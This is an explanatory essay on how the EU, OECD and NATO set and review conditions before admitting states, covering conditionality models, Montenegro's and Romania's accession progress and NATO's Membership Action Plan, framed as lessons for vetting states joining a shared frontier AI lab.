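# Accession conditions and pre-membership review in international institutions, and their use for a shared frontier AI lab

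## Why institutions set conditions before admitting a state

Accession conditionality means requiring an applicant to make certain changes before it can join an international institution. The European Union asks applicants for stable democratic institutions, a market economy and laws that match its own (the Copenhagen criteria). NATO members expect a new member to be able to protect the secrets they will share with it, and countries that export nuclear technology expect a buyer to accept international inspectors. Here, "candidate state" means any state that has applied to join and is under review, whatever the institution calls it.

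The same practice could serve a shared frontier AI lab, which several governments would own or oversee together to develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the time. Admitting a state to such a lab would be unusually sensitive because the new member would gain access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Its officials and engineers would also work beside the lab's staff and learn its methods. The other members could later expel the state, but they could not take back what its people had learned or retrieve a leaked copy of the weights. The founders would therefore need to find out what they could about a state before admitting it, and older institutions have decades of experience with how much such a review can establish.

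### Conditions, clearance and decision

Joining an institution involves three steps that are easy to confuse. First, the institution's members set conditions in a treaty, a published list or a private understanding. Reviewers, who may be the institution's own staff, a committee of officials or visiting experts, then check whether the candidate meets those conditions. A finding that it does is technical clearance. Finally, the existing members decide whether to admit the candidate, and they may weigh things the reviewers did not examine.

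Members can refuse a candidate that passed its review or admit one whose review found gaps. After Macedonia (now North Macedonia) became an official EU candidate in 2005, the European Commission, the EU's executive, repeatedly recommended that accession talks begin. Greece blocked them from 2009 because it objected to the country's name. Those talks were only a stage on the way to membership, but members are equally free to disregard the review at the final vote. Whether a state was admitted is therefore poor evidence of whether it passed its review.

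### Why leverage is highest before entry

The standard account of how conditions change a government's behaviour is the external incentives model, which Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier built from the EU's eastern enlargement. *Governance by conditionality* (2004) reported on their collaborative project, which compared many policy areas across the Central and Eastern European candidates. It concluded that whether candidates adopted EU rules depended mainly on how credible the EU's conditions were and how much their governments stood to lose at home by adopting the rules.

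The model treats accession as a bargain. The EU names the rules it wants adopted and the reward it will give in return. If a government refuses, the EU usually withholds the reward but doesn't punish it further. In their later reassessment, *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2017), Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier argue that the bargain works when the reward is large and close in time, the conditions are clear, the EU is credible, and the reforms are not too difficult domestically. Vague conditions lead governments to delay or to take the wrong measures. Reforms are difficult when they threaten a government's hold on power, harm groups that can block them, or require money and staff the state lacks.

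Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier state the rule in words. A simple numerical version is that a government complies when

reward × credibility > domestic cost of adoption.

Suppose a government values EU membership at 100 and counts the required reforms as a loss of 40. If it thinks the chance that the EU will keep its promise of membership is 0.5, the expected reward is 50 and it complies. At 0.3, the expected reward is 30 and it does not. The threshold is 0.4. A government may therefore reject reforms it would otherwise have made, for the same reward, because it has become less sure of being admitted.

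A candidate must believe both that it will get in if it complies and that it will stay out if it does not. Its incentive to reform depends on the difference between those two probabilities. A government that expects admission with probability 0.9 if it reforms and 0.6 if it does nothing gains only 0.3 × 100 = 30 from reforming, which is less than the cost of 40. Bargaining power affects the two beliefs in opposite ways. The less the EU needs a candidate, the more believable its threat to exclude and the less believable its promise to admit. As negotiations advance and the EU invests in preparing the candidate, the promise becomes more credible and the threat less so. The EU's leverage is therefore greatest at some point before entry, but not necessarily just before it, which is one reason to attach conditions to intermediate stages. Croatia cooperated with the Yugoslav war-crimes tribunal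 when the EU made the start of negotiations depend on the arrest of General Gotovina, then a suspect. In December 2010, when the talks were near their end, Croatia's drive against corruption led to the arrest of a former prime minister.

After entry, the state already has the reward, so only the threat of sanctions remains. Suppose a fine would cost the government 20 and it sees an even chance of being fined. The expected penalty is 10. Much of the original 40 is spent by then, but reforms are also a burden to maintain, since an independent regulator keeps annoying powerful firms and courts keep ruling against ministers. The government is now better off dropping any rule whose upkeep is a burden of more than 10.

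Statistical work broadly supports the model's account of candidates. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008) followed 36 countries in the EU's eastern and Mediterranean neighbourhood from 1988 to 2004 and found that EU political conditions had strong effects on democracy where the EU offered membership in return. Börzel and Schimmelfennig (2017), in *Coming together or drifting apart?*, also found a robust effect of accession conditionality in Eastern Europe.

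The model implies that compliance should fall in every area once a state joins, but compliance with ordinary EU law did not. Between 2008 and 2015, most of the states that had joined from 2004 onwards received fewer formal infringement warnings than most older members, with Poland the main exception. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier call this puzzling on their own theory. Part of the explanation may be that some candidates set up stronger administrative bodies for applying EU law while under review, and these states performed better afterwards. The EU can also penalise members that break ordinary EU law, because the Commission can take them to court and the court can impose fines. It has few comparable sanctions for breaches of democracy and the rule of law. Suspending a member's rights requires the agreement of all the other governments, and EU institutions could not reverse the concentration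 of power in Hungary after 2010 or in Poland after 2015. How far an institution's leverage drops at entry therefore seems to depend on which penalties it can impose without asking every member.

### Conditions as a filter

Conditions can be useful even if they change nobody's behaviour, because they can reveal which states were willing all along. Suppose two candidates each expect a reward of 50. The first already runs its affairs much as the institution wants, so the burden of full compliance is only 10, while for the second it is 60. Only the first completes the reforms, which shows the members that it was the willing one. They could not have learned this by asking.

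This second purpose, screening, is in tension with the first. If the expected reward rises to 90, both states comply. The institution has then induced the reluctant state to reform, but it can no longer tell the two apart, because a reviewer who finds the same laws in force in both will clear both. The two states are still likely to behave differently once they have received the reward.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to separate the two effects with data. Her case was Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which a state promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions such as trade. The states concerned were already IMF members, so this was acceptance of a further obligation and not admission to a club. The procedure nevertheless resembles accession: Fund officials press a country to lift its restrictions and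 generally urge it to sign only once it has done so.

States that signed the treaty restricted payments far less often than states that had not, but much of the change came before they signed. In yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 cases (about 26%), and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746 (about 76%). Among states that went on to sign, the share with restrictions began to fall about four years before signing, dropped from 70% to 31%, and rose somewhat from about two years after signing. States that would eventually sign also restricted less than states that never did, even long before they signed. Comparing signatories with non-signatories therefore cannot separate the treaty's effect from existing differences between states that chose to sign and states that did not.

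To correct for this, von Stein estimated one equation for whether a state signs and two more for whether signatories and non-signatories restrict payments. Each equation includes a term for unmeasured causes, such as a government's real commitment to open markets. If the unmeasured causes of signing also make restrictions less likely, an ordinary regression wrongly includes their effect in its estimate of the treaty's effect. Among signatories, the unmeasured causes of signing and of restricting were negatively correlated (−0.53), as she expected. With the correction, signing lowered the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a state had liberalised and by almost nothing later. Beth Simmons, whose data she used, had earlier estimated the effect at up to 27 points. Von Stein thought the work needed to qualify had deterred the states that would have cheated.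 She added that the Fund was probably better at keeping unsuitable states out than at getting suitable ones to sign.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) disagreed in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They accept that treaties screen states but argue that treaties also constrain them. A government that meant to comply can still meet a crisis in which cheating is tempting, and its public promise then gives it a reason to hold out. They also count reform before signature as partly an effect of the treaty, because a government that expects others to hold it to a promise will get ready first. They raise a serious statistical objection as well. One variable in von Stein's signing equation equals one only for states that have already signed, so it predicts signature perfectly, which makes the method's estimates unreliable. When they kept her other modelling choices and switched only the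 correction for selection on and off, the estimated first-year effect went from about 14 points to 10. Most of the gap between 27 and 13 came from other choices, above all how each model handled the passage of time.

The exchange doesn't settle how large the treaty's own effect is, but both sides agree that the states which sign differ from those which do not. Reform shortly before entry is therefore hard for a reviewer to interpret. A government may have reformed to gain the reward of membership, or it may have applied because it was already reforming, and these explanations give different grounds for confidence about its conduct after admission.

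Institutions can also use screening to control the order in which states join. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) start from the trade-off between breadth and depth. The more states an agreement includes at the outset, the less demanding its rules usually have to be. They argue that founders can ease this trade-off by admitting states in order of how much cooperation each wants. The keenest states can agree on demanding rules among themselves, and more reluctant states can join later, when those rules are already in force. Downs and colleagues tested the idea on the history of the EU and twenty environmental agreements. Under such a scheme, members can use an entry condition to judge when a state's preferences have come close enough to their own.

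### Clubs of friends

Both purposes assume that members care chiefly about what a candidate does. Christina Davis, a political scientist at Harvard, disputes that in her book *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023). Her summary of the argument, *Who Joins the Club?* (Davis 2025), says that most international organisations have deliberately vague entry rules, few require a standard review of compliance, and members usually decide by vote. She argues that members use this freedom to admit their geopolitical friends faster and with fewer conditions than their rivals. Her evidence includes a statistical study of more than 200 economic organisations, in which alliances and similar voting at the United Nations predict membership, as does trade. She told Genieser in *Members Only*, a Harvard interview, that the organisations are like a golf club, where sponsors and hidden rules count, rather than a soccer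 team, which picks players on performance. A Korean official had told her that when his country sounded out the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, in the 1980s, it was politely told that the organisation was exclusive and got no clear account of what it lacked.

If Davis is right, the decision about whom to admit matters more than the conditions, which are partly a pretext. Both friends and rivals of the leading members would then have less reason to reform. Suppose membership is worth 100 to each state. A friend expects to get in with probability 0.95 if it reforms and 0.7 if it does not, so reform gains it 25. A rival expects a probability of 0.2 with reform and zero without, so reform gains it 20. If reform brings domestic losses of 40, neither state will reform, and the friend will still have a 0.7 chance of admission. Davis expects little reform where states join mainly for status.

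Davis's thesis has limits, some of which she concedes. Stone (2023), in a review of *Discriminatory Clubs*, notes that alliances may be a proxy for things such as shared culture or ideology, and that Davis is careful about claiming causation. For most organisations, the data show who joined but not who applied, so a rival may be absent because it never applied. The World Trade Organization is an exception. Davis and a co-author had both application and accession dates there, and alliance ties predicted both. Gutner (2024), reviewing the same book, points to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China created and which Britain, Germany, France and India joined as founders although they were not China's security partners.

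Favouritism at entry has lasting effects because members rarely leave or expel one another. Davis argues that loose rules let in some states that comply poorly, that these states stay because there is no working way to expel them, and that organisations grow too large to function well. Dissatisfied members may then set up a narrower body, as governments did when they moved trade bargaining from the deadlocked World Trade Organization to smaller agreements.

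## Reviews against a written rulebook: the EU and the OECD

When South Korea approached the OECD about joining in the 1980s, the OECD did not tell it clearly what it lacked. Today the OECD gives each candidate state a written roadmap, and more than twenty committees examine the candidate against the organisation's standards. The EU compares a candidate with the whole body of EU law. These reviews are among the most detailed any international institution carries out before admitting a state, and they leave much less to the reviewers' discretion than those of the clubs Davis describes.

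### What the EU requires

The EU's national leaders set its general conditions for membership at a summit in Copenhagen in June 1993. A candidate state must have stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It must have a functioning market economy and be able to cope with competition inside the EU. It must also be able to take on the obligations of membership, including the aims of political, economic and monetary union. The leaders named the EU's own capacity to absorb new members as a further consideration. At Madrid in 1995 they added that candidates should adapt their administrations so that officials could apply EU law in practice.

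Most of the written rulebook covers the condition about obligations. Those obligations are the *acquis*, the whole body of EU law, which the EU divides into 35 chapters for negotiation. The Commission checks 33 of them against the candidate's own law, and the last two cover the EU's institutions and leftover matters. In areas such as food safety or customs, a reviewer can compare a national statute directly with an EU directive. The political condition has far less text behind it, although it covers the subjects where a candidate's conduct is hardest to judge. EU law contains no model for appointing judges or running a prosecution service, so the Commission relies on outside standards, especially those of the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation.

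### From application to screening

The procedure rests on Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union. Any European state that respects the EU's values and is committed to promoting them may apply to the Council, where ministers of the member states meet. The Council decides unanimously, after consulting the Commission and obtaining the European Parliament's consent. The member states and the candidate agree a treaty on the terms of admission, which all of them must ratify. The governments and the Commission developed the chapters and benchmarks through practice rather than writing them into Article 49, and have revised them several times without amending the Treaty on European Union.

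After a country applies to join the EU, the Council asks the Commission for an opinion, and the Commission sends the applicant a questionnaire about its laws, institutions and economy. Montenegro, which applied in December 2008, had to answer more than 2,000 questions. The Commission then recommends whether the applicant should receive "candidate status", which the EU's leaders grant by unanimity. This status does not give the country a right to start negotiating. Montenegro received it in December 2010 and began talks in June 2012, according to Libnanews' *Montenegro* (2026).

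In the next stage, screening, Commission officials first explain to the candidate's officials what each part of EU law requires. At later meetings the candidate's officials set out what their own law provides, where it falls short and when they expect to change it. The Commission reports the gaps to the Council. The European Commission's *2025 Communication on EU enlargement policy* (2025) recorded that Ukraine and Moldova had finished screening that autumn. By then both had adopted roadmaps for reforming the rule of law, public administration and democratic institutions. The Commission judged three groups of chapters ready to open, but they had not been opened, partly because Hungary was blocking Ukraine.

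### Chapters, benchmarks and clusters

A benchmark is a stated result that a candidate must show before a stage of the process opens or closes. An opening benchmark may require an action plan or a basic law. A closing benchmark requires more, such as a working competition authority or a payment agency that can handle EU farm subsidies. The two rule-of-law chapters, 23 (judiciary and fundamental rights) and 24 (justice, freedom and security), also have interim benchmarks, which test whether the candidate has carried out the plans it adopted at the start.

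When the Commission finds that a candidate has met a chapter's closing benchmarks, it proposes that the member states close the chapter. If they agree unanimously, they close it with the candidate at an accession conference. The closure is provisional, and the EU may reopen the chapter until the two sides have settled all of them. Since talks can last well over a decade, this protects the EU if its own law changes or the candidate relapses.

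The EU revised the method in 2020. It had previously opened chapters one at a time, and it now groups them into six clusters:

- fundamentals
- internal market
- competitiveness and inclusive growth
- green agenda and sustainable connectivity
- resources, agriculture and cohesion
- external relations

The members open a whole cluster with one decision but still close each chapter separately. The old method required 66 unanimous decisions to open and close 33 chapters. The new one requires 39, six to open the clusters and 33 to close the chapters. Montenegro took seven and a half years to open its chapters, from December 2012 to June 2020. Albania opened all six clusters in just over a year but had provisionally closed only four chapters by November 2026, according to Babel's *The European Commission published a report on EU enlargement* (2026).

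The EU opens negotiations on the fundamentals cluster first and closes them last. The cluster covers the rule of law, fundamental rights, democratic institutions, public administration and the economic criteria. The EU will not provisionally close any other chapter until the candidate has met the interim benchmarks in chapters 23 and 24. A government therefore cannot close chapters it finds easy, such as fisheries or statistics, while it puts off reform of the courts. The order also gives the EU leverage until the end of negotiations over the reforms that rulers have most reason to resist.

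The rule that the fundamentals cluster closes last applies to the cluster as a whole, so individual chapters within it can close earlier. Montenegro has closed three of them, public procurement, statistics and financial control, while chapters in other clusters remain open. In practice, the cluster stays open because of the judiciary and home-affairs chapters.

The 2020 revision also made progress easier to reverse. If a candidate stagnates or slides back, members can pause talks in some areas, suspend them altogether, reopen closed chapters, cut funding or withdraw other benefits. Earlier negotiating mandates already allowed suspension after a serious breach of EU values. The revision added smaller penalties, which members may be more willing to use. Serbia's stagnation has so far led to a standstill. The Commission's 2025 communication counted 22 of 35 chapters open and two provisionally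 closed, and Serbia had opened its last cluster in December 2021. A year later, according to The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress*, the Commission found that Serbia had made no substantive progress in the talks.

### How the Commission grades a candidate

Each autumn the Commission publishes a report on every country in the process. Since 2015 it has used standard wording to give two grades in each area. The first describes how prepared the country is, on a five-step scale: early stage, some level of preparation, moderately prepared, good level of preparation and well advanced. The second describes the past year's change as backsliding, no progress, limited progress, some progress, good progress or very good progress. Officials also use grades between these steps. Separate grades show when a well-prepared country has stopped reforming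 or a poorly prepared one is moving fast.

The Commission takes evidence from the candidate's government, the member states, the European Parliament, international organisations and non-governmental groups. It also uses comparative indices, reports from its office in the candidate's capital and the findings of visiting experts. As a rule, it counts only laws and measures the country has adopted, not draft bills.

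On the rule of law, the Commission also looks for a track record, meaning evidence that the authorities have applied a law or system over time. In its 2025 communication, it credited Albania with completing the first round of vetting for judges and prosecutors and with further good results from its special anti-corruption body. It still asked for more results against high-level corruption.

Some of the evidence is a simple count, such as how often a candidate joins the EU's foreign-policy positions, including sanctions. In 2025 the Commission reported full alignment for Albania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, and a low rate for Serbia. It added that applying the sanctions remained a challenge in Bosnia, so full alignment does not guarantee enforcement.

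The Commission does not publish a formula for turning all this into a grade, so an outsider cannot recalculate one. The steps between grades also may not be equal. Moving from "some level" to "moderately prepared" on statistics may require a new software system, while the same move on the judiciary may take a decade. An average grade across all the chapters therefore means little. The grades are mainly useful for tracking one country in one area from year to year, and even then a reader has to trust that different officials apply the words in the same way. The members use the benchmarks, not the grades, to decide whether to open or close a chapter.

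### Montenegro's progress through the stages

By late 2024, after more than twelve years of negotiations, Montenegro had provisionally closed three chapters. It has since provisionally closed 22 more. A European Parliament text on Montenegro (2026) gives the conference dates from December 2024 to March 2026, and Mondo's *Crna Gora privremeno zatvorila 25 od 33 poglavlja* names the chapters.

| Accession conference | Chapters provisionally closed | Running total |
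|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2017 | Science; education and culture; external relations | 3 |
| 16 December 2024 | Intellectual property; information society and media; enterprise and industry | 6 |
| 27 June 2025 | Public procurement | 7 |
| 16 December 2025 | Establishment and services; movement of capital; company law; agriculture; fisheries | 12 |
| 26 January 2026 | Financial control | 13 |
| 17 March 2026 | Trans-European networks | 14 |
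| 15 June 2026 | Movement of workers; consumer and health protection | 16 |
| July 2026 | Competition; customs union | 18 |
| 12 October 2026 | Economic and monetary policy; statistics; social policy and employment | 21 |
| 6 November 2026 | Movement of goods; food safety | 23 |
| 19 November 2026 | Taxation; regional policy | 25 |

The rule about interim benchmarks explains part of this pattern. Montenegro opened the two rule-of-law chapters in December 2013 and had to meet 83 interim benchmarks. Other chapters could not close until the members accepted, in June 2024, that it had met them. Work that officials had already completed on those other chapters could then count towards closing them.

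The EU's own interests had also changed. In its 2025 communication, the Commission called enlargement a key geopolitical tool while insisting that the process remained strict and based on merit. Both may be true, but the geopolitical interest makes how fast a candidate closes chapters an unreliable measure of how fast it reforms. Montenegro might have closed fewer chapters with the same laws if member states had been less eager to admit a new member.

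Preparations for Montenegro's membership began before the talks had ended. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, reported in *Commission presents financial package for Montenegro's EU accession* that the Council set up a working group in May 2026 to draft the accession treaty, though the Cypriot ministry then chairing the Council dated the group to April. Sixteen chapters were provisionally closed by the time the Commission presented the package. The Commission put the budgetary cost of Montenegro's admission at €3.2 billion, about €5,000 for each of its roughly 630,000 inhabitants, although Montenegro would also pay into the budget. Few other institutions can offer a candidate a reward on this scale.

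In its latest enlargement package, of 4 November 2026, the Commission judged that Montenegro had met the conditions for closing all the remaining chapters, Babel reports. It thinks talks could end by December 2026 and the two sides could sign a treaty in June 2027. All 27 members and Montenegro would then have to ratify the treaty, and Montenegro hopes to join in 2028.

The package also included one-year roadmaps, a new kind of document, for Montenegro, Albania, Moldova and Ukraine. Libnanews lists energy and transport among the chapters planned for Montenegro's first round of closures, with justice, fundamental rights and the environment to follow. Neither energy nor transport had closed by 19 November, and The New Union Post's *Montenegro inches forward in nail-biting EU negotiations* (2026) described the talks as slightly behind the Commission's schedule.

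The eight remaining chapters cover financial services, transport, energy, the judiciary and fundamental rights, justice and home affairs, the environment, foreign and security policy, and the budget. The foreign-policy chapter shows that a candidate can meet the technical requirements and still lack a member state's consent. Montenegro aligns fully with EU foreign policy, but Croatia's prime minister, Andrej Plenković, said in late November that the chapter would stay open until the two countries settled their land border, according to Koha Jonë's *Kroacia kushtëzon anëtarësimin e Malit të Zi në BE*.

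The EU is also trying to keep some leverage after the treaty is signed. According to Libnanews, the Commission plans regular assessments until the day of entry and a last-resort clause that would let the EU postpone entry after a serious setback. In 2025 the Commission had said that future treaties would need stronger safeguards against backsliding. In *Montenegro targets EU accession treaty in summer 2027* (2026), Montenegro's president, Jakov Milatović, told the Azerbaijani news agency Report that the safeguards would apply for ten years and that he did not object to them. The safeguards are meant to fill the gap in sanctions that Hungary and Poland exposed. Whether they work will depend on who can trigger them and by what vote.

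### The OECD's roadmap

The OECD's rulebook is lighter than the EU's. It contains decisions, which bind members, and many more recommendations and declarations, which do not. A candidate state must state its position on every instrument that applies to all members. The OECD has no equivalent of the EU's opening and closing conferences, so a candidate passes no formal stage until the committees begin to approve it.

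The procedure starts with a decision by the OECD Council, in which all members sit, to open accession discussions. The Council then adopts a roadmap for that country. The one that the OECD (2024) adopted for Indonesia gives the sequence in detail:

1. Indonesia prepares an initial memorandum, a self-assessment of how its laws, policies and practices compare with each legal instrument. Where it falls short, it proposes changes and a schedule. The OECD's permanent staff, the Secretariat, review the draft before Indonesia formally submits it.
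2. The Secretariat gathers further information and writes a background report for each committee. In practice its staff use questionnaires and fact-finding missions to the candidate's capital.
3. The committees discuss the report with Indonesia, sometimes in several rounds, and also meet without it. A committee's chair may write to the government with the problems found and the changes recommended.
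4. Each committee decides which reforms Indonesia must adopt before the review can end. Once satisfied, it adopts a formal opinion for the Council.
5. When every committee has done so, the Council receives all the opinions as one package. Indonesia submits a final statement accepting the obligations of membership, and the Council decides whether to invite it.

Twenty-six committees are reviewing Indonesia, on subjects from bribery and taxation to fisheries and shipbuilding. Each assesses whether Indonesia is willing and able to implement the OECD instruments in its field, and compares Indonesian policy with what members regard as best practice. Committees can judge ability from evidence such as staff, budgets and laws, but willingness is much harder to observe because a reluctant government may pass the same reforms as a willing one.

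The Council itself separately assesses whether the candidate shares the members' values, both throughout the process and at the final decision. Under the roadmap, Indonesia must show this "like-mindedness" in its statements and actions towards the OECD, and members may also consider how it behaves in other international bodies. A candidate can therefore receive every formal opinion and still fail on a criterion that no committee has examined.

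The candidate has no deadline and, under the roadmap, has only to meet the requirements within a reasonable time. The timetable depends largely on how fast it supplies information and passes reforms. The Council may change the roadmap along the way. If members adopt new standards after the memorandum, the candidate has to assess itself against those too.

### Romania and Argentina

Romania applied to the OECD in April 2004 and waited almost eighteen years for the Council to open discussions in January 2022. The committee stage then moved quickly. By early April 2026 Romania had 24 of the 25 formal opinions it needed, seven of them issued that year, according to Romania Insider's *Romania receives 24th favorable opinion out of 25 needed to join OECD*. The 24th came from the Investment Committee on 2 April, after a review that involved the central bank, the financial regulator and several ministries.

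*Romania passes Fiscal Affairs Committee evaluation under OECD accession procedures* (Ernst, 2026) describes part of such a review from the candidate's side. Finance minister Alexandru Nazare took a delegation to Paris and presented Romania's economic record to 38 representatives in the committee that reviews members' economies. Ten subsidiary groups took part in the separate tax review, and Nazare said all of them gave Romania top marks. The public cannot easily check his account against the committee's reasoning.

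The economic committee's opinion also shows that approval can have a limited meaning. Mediafax's *România obține avizul formal al Comitetului de Analiză Economică și de Dezvoltare* (2026) reports that the committee measured Romania against broad principles, including a sound framework for macroeconomic policy and strong institutions. At about the same time, the OECD urged Romania in a report to make its public finances more sustainable, broaden its tax base and improve tax compliance. The two judgements are compatible because a formal opinion certifies that a country's policies are close enough to the members' practice, and many members have weak public finances too.

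After the Investment Committee, only trade remained. *România a bifat toate condițiile tehnice pentru OCDE* (Gheorghe, 2026) reports that President Nicușor Dan announced on 1 September that Romania had met all 25 groups of technical conditions and was waiting for the political decision. Earlier in the year, according to Calea Europeană's *Oana Țoiu*, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, had said that an invitation might come as soon as June, but it did not. AGERPRES's *PM-designate Niculescu on Romania's accession to OECD* (2026) reports that on 10 October the prime minister-designate, Luca Niculescu, said that Romania was technically ready but that "one small detail" remained. In early November Niculescu, by then prime minister, repeated to Cormann by telephone that Romania wanted to join as soon as possible, according to ACTMedia's *PM Niculescu : Romania remains fully committed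 to joining OECD* (2026). Romania thus appears to have technical clearance but no admission decision.

Argentina is several years behind Romania. The Council opened discussions with both on the same day, but adopted Argentina's roadmap only in 2024, and Argentina submitted its initial memorandum in November 2025. El Cronista's *La OCDE recortó 1,6 puntos el crecimiento de Argentina* (2026) reported in June that more than 20 committees were examining the country and that full membership would take several more years, although the government wanted to go faster. Foreign minister Pablo Quirno described accession as a way to strengthen institutions and support the government's reforms. In July the lower house of Congress set up a parliamentary friendship group with the OECD. The group may help, because many of the changes that committees request need legislation, and the next government will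 have to keep them.

### Who writes the evidence and who checks it

In both institutions, the candidate writes the first assessment of its own compliance. The OECD relies on this self-assessment more heavily, because every committee starts from the candidate's memorandum. Self-assessment is inexpensive and makes a government examine its own law, often for the first time across all ministries, but it also lets the government be the first to present some problems as minor. The EU's questionnaire and screening have the same weakness, but the Commission then writes its own report every year until the process ends, drawing on sources the government does not control.

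In both institutions, the body that helps a candidate also takes part in assessing it. The OECD Secretariat advises the candidate on its memorandum and then writes the background reports that committees use to judge it. The Commission pays for reforms, advises on them and grades the result. This gives reviewers detailed knowledge of the country, but also a stake in its success, because a candidate's failure after years of assistance reflects poorly on its adviser.

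The OECD's final examiners are officials from the member states. Tax officials review the tax system and competition officials review the competition authority, so the reviewers know from their own work how a rule can fail. They also represent their governments, and OECD committees normally act by consensus, so a member with an objection can delay a technical opinion as well as the final decision. In the EU, the Commission assesses the candidate independently of the member governments, which can still refuse to act on its findings at each stage. Outsiders can tell more easily in the EU when a delay is political, because the Commission will often have said publicly that the candidate is ready.

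The OECD's review is less open than the EU's. Under Indonesia's roadmap, the discussions are confidential in principle, to allow frank exchanges. The Secretariat may publish background reports, but without the committees' final evaluation of the two main questions, which goes only to the Council. Confidentiality may encourage a government to admit problems that it would deny in public, but it also gives journalists, opposition parties and local experts, who may know that an official answer is wrong, less chance to correct it. The European Commission, by contrast, invites their evidence and publishes its conclusions.

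A candidate can negotiate little of substance in either process. In the EU it must accept the whole *acquis*, and the talks are mostly about when each rule will start to apply. Poland, for example, negotiated a twelve-year delay before it had to let other EU citizens buy its farmland freely. Existing members also use transition periods to protect themselves, and most kept limits on workers from the states that joined in 2004. An OECD candidate may enter a reservation to a legal instrument only where this fits existing members' practice. It has more flexibility on policy, because "best practice" allows several acceptable answers. OECD committees may also let some follow-up work continue after accession and ask the new member to report back, but the candidate must first adopt every reform they consider essential.

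The lengths of the two processes are hard to compare. Montenegro's EU talks will have lasted fourteen and a half years if they end in December 2026, while the OECD committees finished reviewing Romania in about four and a half. But Romania was already an EU member when those reviews started, with much of the relevant law in place, and the OECD's rulebook is smaller and mostly not binding. Romania has waited longer since applying, at 22 years against Montenegro's 18.

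Most of Romania's wait, almost eighteen years, came before the OECD began its review. At that stage, the OECD's members still have the wide discretion that Davis describes. The Council chooses which countries to review by four criteria: like-mindedness, whether the country is a "significant player", mutual benefit and global considerations. A candidate cannot meet these by passing a law, and no committee reports on them in public. A written rulebook limits what reviewers can ask of a candidate only once the review is under way.

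## NATO Membership Action Plans and the protection of classified information

NATO prepares candidate states for membership through a procedure that resembles the EU's, with chapters, yearly plans and progress reports. But it has never adopted a list of conditions that a candidate must meet, and no stage of the procedure ends with a finding that a candidate has passed. NATO is much stricter about classified information. It has detailed rules on how a state must protect the information it receives, and inspectors who check whether the state's system follows them.

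### Article 10 and the 1995 study

Article 10 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 allows, but does not require, the members to invite any other European state that can further the treaty's principles and contribute to the security of the North Atlantic area. The members must agree unanimously to invite a state.

After the Cold War, several Central European countries wanted to join NATO, and the United States pressed for more definite admission criteria. Congress put its own criteria, including respect for democratic principles and human rights, into the NATO Participation Act of 1994 (US Helsinki Commission, 2016). The Congressional Research Service's *NATO* reported that the Clinton administration would propose at a ministerial meeting that December that the allies begin drawing up their own criteria. The foreign ministers ordered an internal study instead of adopting a list. The Secretary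 General presented the study to government representatives from the partner countries on 28 September 1995 (NATO, *Introductory Remarks by the Secretary General at the Presentation to Partners*, 1995).

The opening chapter of NATO's enlargement study, *Purposes and Principles of Enlargement*, states that "there is no fixed or rigid list of criteria", a principle that has governed the process since. Under the study, a new member should still be a democracy with civilian control of its armed forces, settle its ethnic and territorial disputes peacefully, contribute to collective defence and pay its share of common budgets. It should also work towards compliance with more than 1,200 military standards and publications. The allies decide by consensus, one country at a time, whether admitting it then would add to the security of the North Atlantic area.

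Several passages suggest that the allies kept this freedom because they judge a candidate by how its admission would affect everyone's security, which depends partly on events outside the candidate's control. A country could complete every reform and still be hard to defend. Members promise to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, and a checklist would have entitled any candidate that completed it to that protection.

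Fixed criteria could also have given outsiders influence. The allies insisted in the study that no country outside NATO should have a veto over enlargement. They made the settlement of territorial disputes "a factor" in their decision rather than an absolute condition, which would have let a hostile neighbour keep a candidate out by keeping a dispute alive. West Germany, which joined in 1955 while Germany was divided, could not have met such a condition.

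The study also sets out the steps for joining. Once the members favour a country, the Secretary General opens talks with it and the country formally confirms that it wants to join. The members then sign a protocol, which each of them must ratify before the country receives its formal invitation and deposits its accession document with the US government. A single member can therefore delay a country's accession at the start and again at ratification, as Türkiye did with Sweden.

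### The Membership Action Plan

NATO launched the Membership Action Plan at its Washington summit in April 1999, a month after Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had joined. The plan, which has five chapters, was meant partly to convince the nine other countries still waiting to join that NATO remained open to new members.

| Chapter | What NATO expects |
|---|---|
| Political and economic | Democracy, the rule of law, peaceful settlement of disputes, civilian control of the armed forces |
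| Defence and military | Forces that can contribute to collective defence and other missions |
| Resources | A sufficient defence budget and the staff and structures to manage it |
| Security | Safeguards for the most sensitive information, in place on accession |
| Legal | National law compatible with the agreements that govern cooperation within NATO |

Each candidate (NATO's term is "aspirant") writes an annual national programme in which it sets its own objectives and targets, describes what it is doing, names the responsible authorities and, where appropriate, gives a schedule. Teams of NATO civilian and military staff discuss the programme with the government and hold workshops on particular problems. NATO and the candidate agree planning targets for the defence chapter and review progress towards them. Each year the allies report on the candidate's progress and discuss the report with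 the candidate in the North Atlantic Council, where all members are represented.

NATO states in the Membership Action Plan that the programme "cannot be considered as a list of criteria for membership" and that it implies neither a timetable nor a guarantee. Candidates choose the activities they find most useful from a list. Even when the yearly report identifies areas for further action, the candidate decides whether to act.

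NATO still uses the annual national programme. Its *Partnership programmes and tools* describes the programme as nationally owned, with a yearly assessment that NATO staff carry out and the allies then approve. Unlike the European Commission's reports, this assessment needs approval from the governments that will decide on admission, so outsiders have little chance of telling a technical judgement from a political one.

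### What candidates lose without fixed criteria

Jeffrey Simon, a researcher at the US National Defense University, examined the first two years of NATO's Membership Action Plan in *Roadmap to NATO Accession* (2001), drawing heavily on a conference held in Sofia that May. He found that the plan set standards in the first yearly cycle, but NATO issued no assessments. In the second cycle, NATO issued assessments that the candidates considered fair and frank. Bulgaria still lacked essential NATO documents and criteria for assessment, and its officials wanted more information to avoid wasting money on the wrong reforms.

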